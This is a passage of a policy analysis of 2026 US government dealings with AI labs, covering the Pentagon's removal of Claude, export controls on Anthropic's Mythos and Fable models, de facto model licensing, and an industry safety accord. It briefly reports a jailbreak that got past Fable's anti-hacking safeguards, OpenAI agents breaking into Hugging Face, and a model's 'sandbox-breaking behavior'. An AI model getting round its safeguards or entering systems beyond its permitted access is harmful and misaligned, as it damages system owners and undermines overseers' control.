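Enforcement is also less certain than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the Pentagon had just threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model and then designated the company a supply chain risk. A company that saw this would hesitate to cut off the military during a war. The government has redacted the contract's section on system oversight, so outsiders can't check how much control OpenAI's staff have. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal and that Altman was in effect asking the public to trust him, Trump and Hegseth.

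The Pentagon's argument that elected officials, not suppliers, should set the limits would also justify the looser contracts. But the government should then tell the public clearly what the law permits. Warren requested the full terms from the Pentagon and asked whether they differed between companies, whether it had offered any company something it had refused Anthropic, and whether it used AI to analyze purchased data. She still had to ask two months after the announcement, which suggests that Congress was not yet supervising these contracts closely. Axios had reported in April that Congress was far from passing any limits of its own.

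The China argument had little to do with any of this. OpenAI explained its decision partly by citing "growing threats from potential adversaries" who were adopting AI, but it didn't name China. Those adversaries had already been there in January, and the change by the end of February was that the Pentagon's only supplier of AI for classified work was about to lose its place.

### Employees at Google and OpenAI

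Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

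In 2018 a similar protest had made Google give up Project Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned over that project, thinks employees have lost leverage because of layoffs and because Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. The DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed and that Anthropic had suffered serious consequences for refusing. In 2018 it could have said neither of these things about its rivals.

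In February, Google dropped out of a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Internal objections may still affect which military projects the company enters, even if they no longer determine whether it sells Gemini to the military.

At least one senior employee resigned from OpenAI during the backlash, and the company changed its contract. Customers were also leaving, so the change can't be credited to employees alone. Employees of both companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. It was unusual for them to side with a competitor against one of their employers' customers, but the brief could not change the contracts their own companies had signed.

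### Removing Claude

On February 27 Trump gave the Pentagon six months, until late August, to stop using Claude. Replacing it took longer than signing the new contracts. The blogger thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude was still the only model running on classified networks after xAI and OpenAI had signed, because their models weren't ready. Scientific American reported that the military had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that a replacement needed security approval first. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months." Users also had to learn the mistakes a new model tends to make.

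The Marine Corps moved quickly, deciding by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were clamoring for Anthropic's newest model in June, while the White House had not said whether they could have it.

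The Air Force's instructions to its contractors show how confused the policy had become. In mid-July it sent many of the largest a letter warning that they would risk all their Pentagon business unless their weapons and control software was free of Anthropic's products by September 1. Within a month it told them to disregard the letter for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article that other outlets republished, reported both instructions.

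The same article describes why the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. They were also testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament." Parts of the agency did lose access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), and the Commerce Department cleared the model's return at the start of July.

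This argument about rival powers came from officials who were using the product, and it seems to have succeeded against the Pentagon's own ban. The NSA's tests with Mythos were probably more persuasive than Anthropic's years of telling Washington that it must not fall behind in AI.

On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including everything in Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) doesn't specify whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, or whether he included the NSA. Two weeks later, the appeals court upheld the designation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so the Pentagon had no legal reason to stop the move.

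On Michael's account, then, the military had replaced Claude in most of its classified work by December, about a month behind the president's schedule at best. It is less certain that the last tenth of the work moved on time. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but two of the press reports they cite on its difficulties date from March, before most of the migration.

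Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he had led the fight against Anthropic and isn't a neutral source. One official at the same conference told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That isn't a fair comparison of the models either, because the official was mainly complaining that the Pentagon's unclassified portal doesn't connect to email or other software.

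### Dependence on a few suppliers

Michael described his warning to Hegseth about relying on Anthropic as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon," according to Fortune (2026). He later said that relying on a single model was a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic, because the leader in AI changes every month or so and the military could have been stuck with a model that fell behind. This is a good argument, and it applied equally in 2025. The Pentagon had signed four developers that July, but only Anthropic's model reached its classified networks. OpenAI says it held back because its safeguards weren't ready, so the Pentagon's dependence resulted partly from how quickly each company chose to move.

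Kahn called the new agreements "long overdue." She expects users to learn more about the models' weaknesses by comparing their answers, provided the Pentagon also trains users not to trust machines too readily. The Pentagon can also get new versions faster. An official told the Times that the Pentagon had integrated a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, which is impressive but leaves little time for testing.

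Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon's negotiating position. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Any developer that wants stricter terms now knows that two others can take over its work. This solves the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic, but it removes most of what people were relying on when they hoped that companies would restrain the military.

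The Pentagon still depends on Palantir, which owns Maven. As Toh and Mullins describe it, the platform also houses data from military sensors, brokers and the open web. Replacing Claude inside Maven took months, and replacing Maven itself would probably be much harder than replacing any one model that runs in it. Open-weight models could reduce the Pentagon's dependence on suppliers, because it could keep a copy that no supplier could withdraw, but it would then have to maintain and test the model itself.

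Having more suppliers also helps only when their products are close substitutes. The Pentagon could replace Claude with ChatGPT in Maven because both were good enough at summarizing intelligence. When one company's model was much better at finding security flaws, the NSA wanted it despite what the Pentagon had said about the company.

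## Government limits on model releases and the rejected slowdown of 2026

In June, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its classified systems, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreigners, citing the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use them. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that the AI industry should slow down. President Trump refused because he wanted to stay ahead of China, although in June officials had treated that rivalry as a reason to hold American models back.

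### The June executive order

The administration became interested in unreleased models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that by late May the White House seemed ready to issue an order and had invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks developers for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The shorter period suited the developers, but the program was voluntary, so officials also had to offer terms that companies would accept.

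The full text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA the central role. Its director uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before the public. Developers can also help the government choose those partners. Because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, officials could see a model considerably more than 30 days before its public release. King & Spalding's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describes the access as up to 30 days before public release.

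The order does not name China, though it mentions theft by "adversaries" and America's "global AI dominance." It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

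### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

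Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

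The last phrase made the order apply inside the United States. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it, which lawyers call a "deemed export." Anthropic therefore needed a license before a Canadian customer or one of its own foreign engineers could use the models. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

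Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The more immediate cause seems to have been a warning from an American company. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company told senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards.

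Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, the jailbreak had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without one. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases.

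The government published no evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute over the jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which is some evidence in its favor, though some of them probably wanted the product back. But officials had good reason to take any gap in the safeguards seriously, because Anthropic itself had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The government could reasonably worry about that even if the June jailbreak was trivial. It is harder to explain why the worry led to an order against one company, with 90 minutes' notice, three days after a release the government had reportedly approved.

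### Whether the department had the authority

Mayer Brown identifies three unusual steps in the department's reasoning. First, the department treated a model itself as controlled technology, when earlier rules had covered only a model's weights. Second, it treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Third, it relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country, including allies.

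The second step is probably the weakest. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, and the bill would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. In May, Anthropic complained that export law didn't cover Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. A month later, the department assumed the law did cover remote use of Anthropic's models.

On June 18 members of Congress from both parties questioned the Commerce Department about its authority. They asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 export control law requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't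 require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to cancel the order, but the controls ended before any court could rule fully on the department's authority.

The export controls ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline because it was open to the public and officials couldn't vet every user. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on a protocol for such cases,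 according to the German broadcaster DW.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to wait. On June 26 OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best way to reach a wider release, but that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

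Some people had suspected that Lutnick's letter was meant to punish Anthropic, since the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. That is less likely to be the whole explanation given how officials treated OpenAI, which had good relations with the administration. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's treatment that officials were making policy for the industry rather than singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after it had launched.

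The case for calling this licensing is stronger on some points than on others:

| | The June 2 order | Lutnick's letter | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer need permission? | No | Yes, for any foreign user | Not formally, but it waited for approval |
| What could happen if it refused? | Nothing stated | Criminal and civil penalties | Nothing stated, two weeks after the letter |
| Could it know the standard in advance? | Partly, since the test is classified | No | No |

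The government has no licensing system, only a voluntary program and one emergency order that lasted 18 days. OpenAI agreed to its delay, but a company can't easily refuse a request from a government that has just forced a rival to withdraw its best products. Developers now have good reason to ask the government before they release a powerful model, and to wait for an answer. This has most of the effect of a licensing system, without the published rules and right of appeal that usually come with one.

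The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, overstates the conflict a little when it calls the letter a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. The order says only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize licensing, and it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Lutnick used one of those laws, so he probably didn't violate the terms of the order, though he did go against the spirit of the White House's denial.

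The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to the secrecy. It argues that without public rules, a president could make his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. No one has reported anything like this, but the published order would not prevent it. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by judges. Anthropic's June statement also supported a power to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

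The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. The group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent.)

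Some critics used the argument about beating China against the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, warned that the limits could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in selling models abroad. The delays were short compared with the American lead, which was roughly four to eight months that spring. Fable was offline for 18 days and GPT-5.6 was limited for 12. Neither delay stopped the companies from training their next models.

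The warning about foreign sales is more persuasive. A business in Toronto lost Fable overnight because of an order from Washington that it could not foresee or appeal. A Chinese open-weight model might be somewhat worse, but if the business ran it on its own servers, nobody else could switch it off. American officials had spent a year urging other countries to build on American AI, and the letter gave those countries a reason to hesitate.

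### The call to slow down

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI later disclosed other cases of its agents misbehaving. On September 12, Amodei said the industry should slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story.

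Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins." He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted guardrails that would preserve America's lead, and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, wanted action to slow the pace of development, but neither he nor Johnson offered a specific plan.

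Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month was an obvious chance to discuss a joint slowdown. Trump said afterwards that they "didn't spend that much time talking about" AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera report. The White House announced one result, a channel between the two governments for handling AI incidents. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, for example, officials could use the channel to explain the accident before Beijing treated it as an attack, though the channel would not make such accidents less likely.

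On September 26, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes." He compared fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax. He also rejected cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was still turning down calls to work with Beijing on AI safety at the start of October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

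Amodei wanted the United States to have a large lead because it would give the country time to work on safety, while Trump cited a large lead as a reason not to take that time. If the country is ahead "by a lot," it is less likely to lose its lead by taking a few months for safety. Trump would have a stronger case against slowing down if the lead were small, but then he was wrong about its size.

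Trump could have made the better argument that Beijing had also rejected American calls to slow development, so the United States might have slowed down alone. He could have used the summit to find out whether Xi would consider joining a slowdown, but by his own account he barely raised the subject.

### "Super Intelligence" and the accord

On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The order makes it a little harder for officials to discuss the danger of such systems, because they must now use the same term for all AI, including a chatbot that helps with passport forms.

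The same day, Trump had lunch with industry leaders and announced a voluntary accord. Its signers were Trump, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and SpaceX's Musk. The text fits on one page. The main terms, as quoted or described by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and by Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, are these:

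- **Internal controls.** Each company puts "robust internal controls" on its AI. The agreed standards include protection against AI systems getting into computers they weren't supposed to enter, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
- **An outside auditor.** An "independent external auditor" or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended.
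- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal and external auditors and from the teams that run the controls.
- **Possible legislation.** The text allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. The companies were already following some of its terms or had promised to. None of the terms limits how quickly a company may train or release a model, so the accord didn't give Amodei what he had asked for 17 days earlier. He signed it, but told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

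Rugaber and colleagues also quote experts who disagreed about its value. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so much on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions.

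Like the rules for corporate accounts, the auditing plan lets a company choose and pay its own auditor, so the company may choose a lenient one. Financial auditors work under published standards and can lose their licenses or face lawsuits if they ignore fraud. AI auditors don't yet have comparable standards, and the accord doesn't create penalties. Still, an outside review of the controls is better than none, especially if the board committee takes the reports seriously.

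### Whether the leaders contradicted themselves

Amodei and Altman appear to have changed their positions. Altman warned the Senate in 2025 that state rules would slow American companies down, and in January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." By September both men wanted the industry to slow down, although China hadn't changed course and no public estimate showed that the American lead had grown to the size Anthropic wanted.

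Amodei's supporters can reply that he had always wanted the lead to buy time for safety. He had also said that people who wanted a pause should produce strong evidence of danger, and the summer's incidents provided some. His supporters can therefore argue that it was sensible to change his policy.

This reply is a stronger argument for slowing down at all than for slowing down for long. Amodei's own example was a six-month pause out of a two-year lead. A quarter of the actual lead would be one or two months, which is not much time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. A longer slowdown would fit his earlier reasoning only if Chinese labs slowed too, either by agreement or because they had less to copy.

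Amodei's September position is compatible with a short slowdown, or with a longer one that includes China, but it is hard to reconcile with his January claim that any substantial slowdown was untenable. He may have become more worried about the models than about China, which would be a reasonable change of mind.

Altman's positions are harder to reconcile, because his case for beating China never included using a lead to be more cautious. Musk has wavered as well. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year.

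A more cynical reading is that leading companies benefit when everyone slows down because it makes them harder to catch. AI had also become unpopular before the midterm elections, so calling for caution was good politics. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that the industry should slow down was unlikely to raise the price. The cynical reading also doesn't explain why Altman, whose company had just suffered the most embarrassing incidents, would draw more attention to them.

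The leaders had made their own request harder to grant by telling officials for two years that the stakes were enormous and China was close behind. Trump relied on the same premises in his answer. He didn't necessarily learn them from the companies, since he already wanted speed and had made AI dominance national policy in his first week back in office. But he could use the companies' arguments to justify rejecting their request.

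### What each side did next

The clearest example of restraint is OpenAI's decision on September 28 to halt the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that "pacing our progress" sometimes includes not training a model. The delay was short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Anthropic also kept going. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026) and raised about $81 billion in its public offering the same month. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, so he can reply that stopping alone would only put Anthropic behind OpenAI and Google. That is a fair point about competition, and he has long given the same reason for not slowing down before China does.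 In October Anthropic had a chance to propose a law that would bind its rivals too. Its leaked draft bill would have given companies the court hearing that Anthropic did not get in June, but the test for blocking a model was so strict that the law would rarely have slowed anyone down.

The government followed up on the accord more than its critics might have expected. In early December the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Meanwhile the administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and Congress moved toward tighter chip controls. Washington was therefore acting on Amodei's plan to widen the US lead over China, after rejecting his proposal to use some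 of that lead for safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic also looked for support abroad. On November 9 they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed Trump's accord, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Even a much stricter text could not have slowed the US-China race unless at least one of the two had signed.
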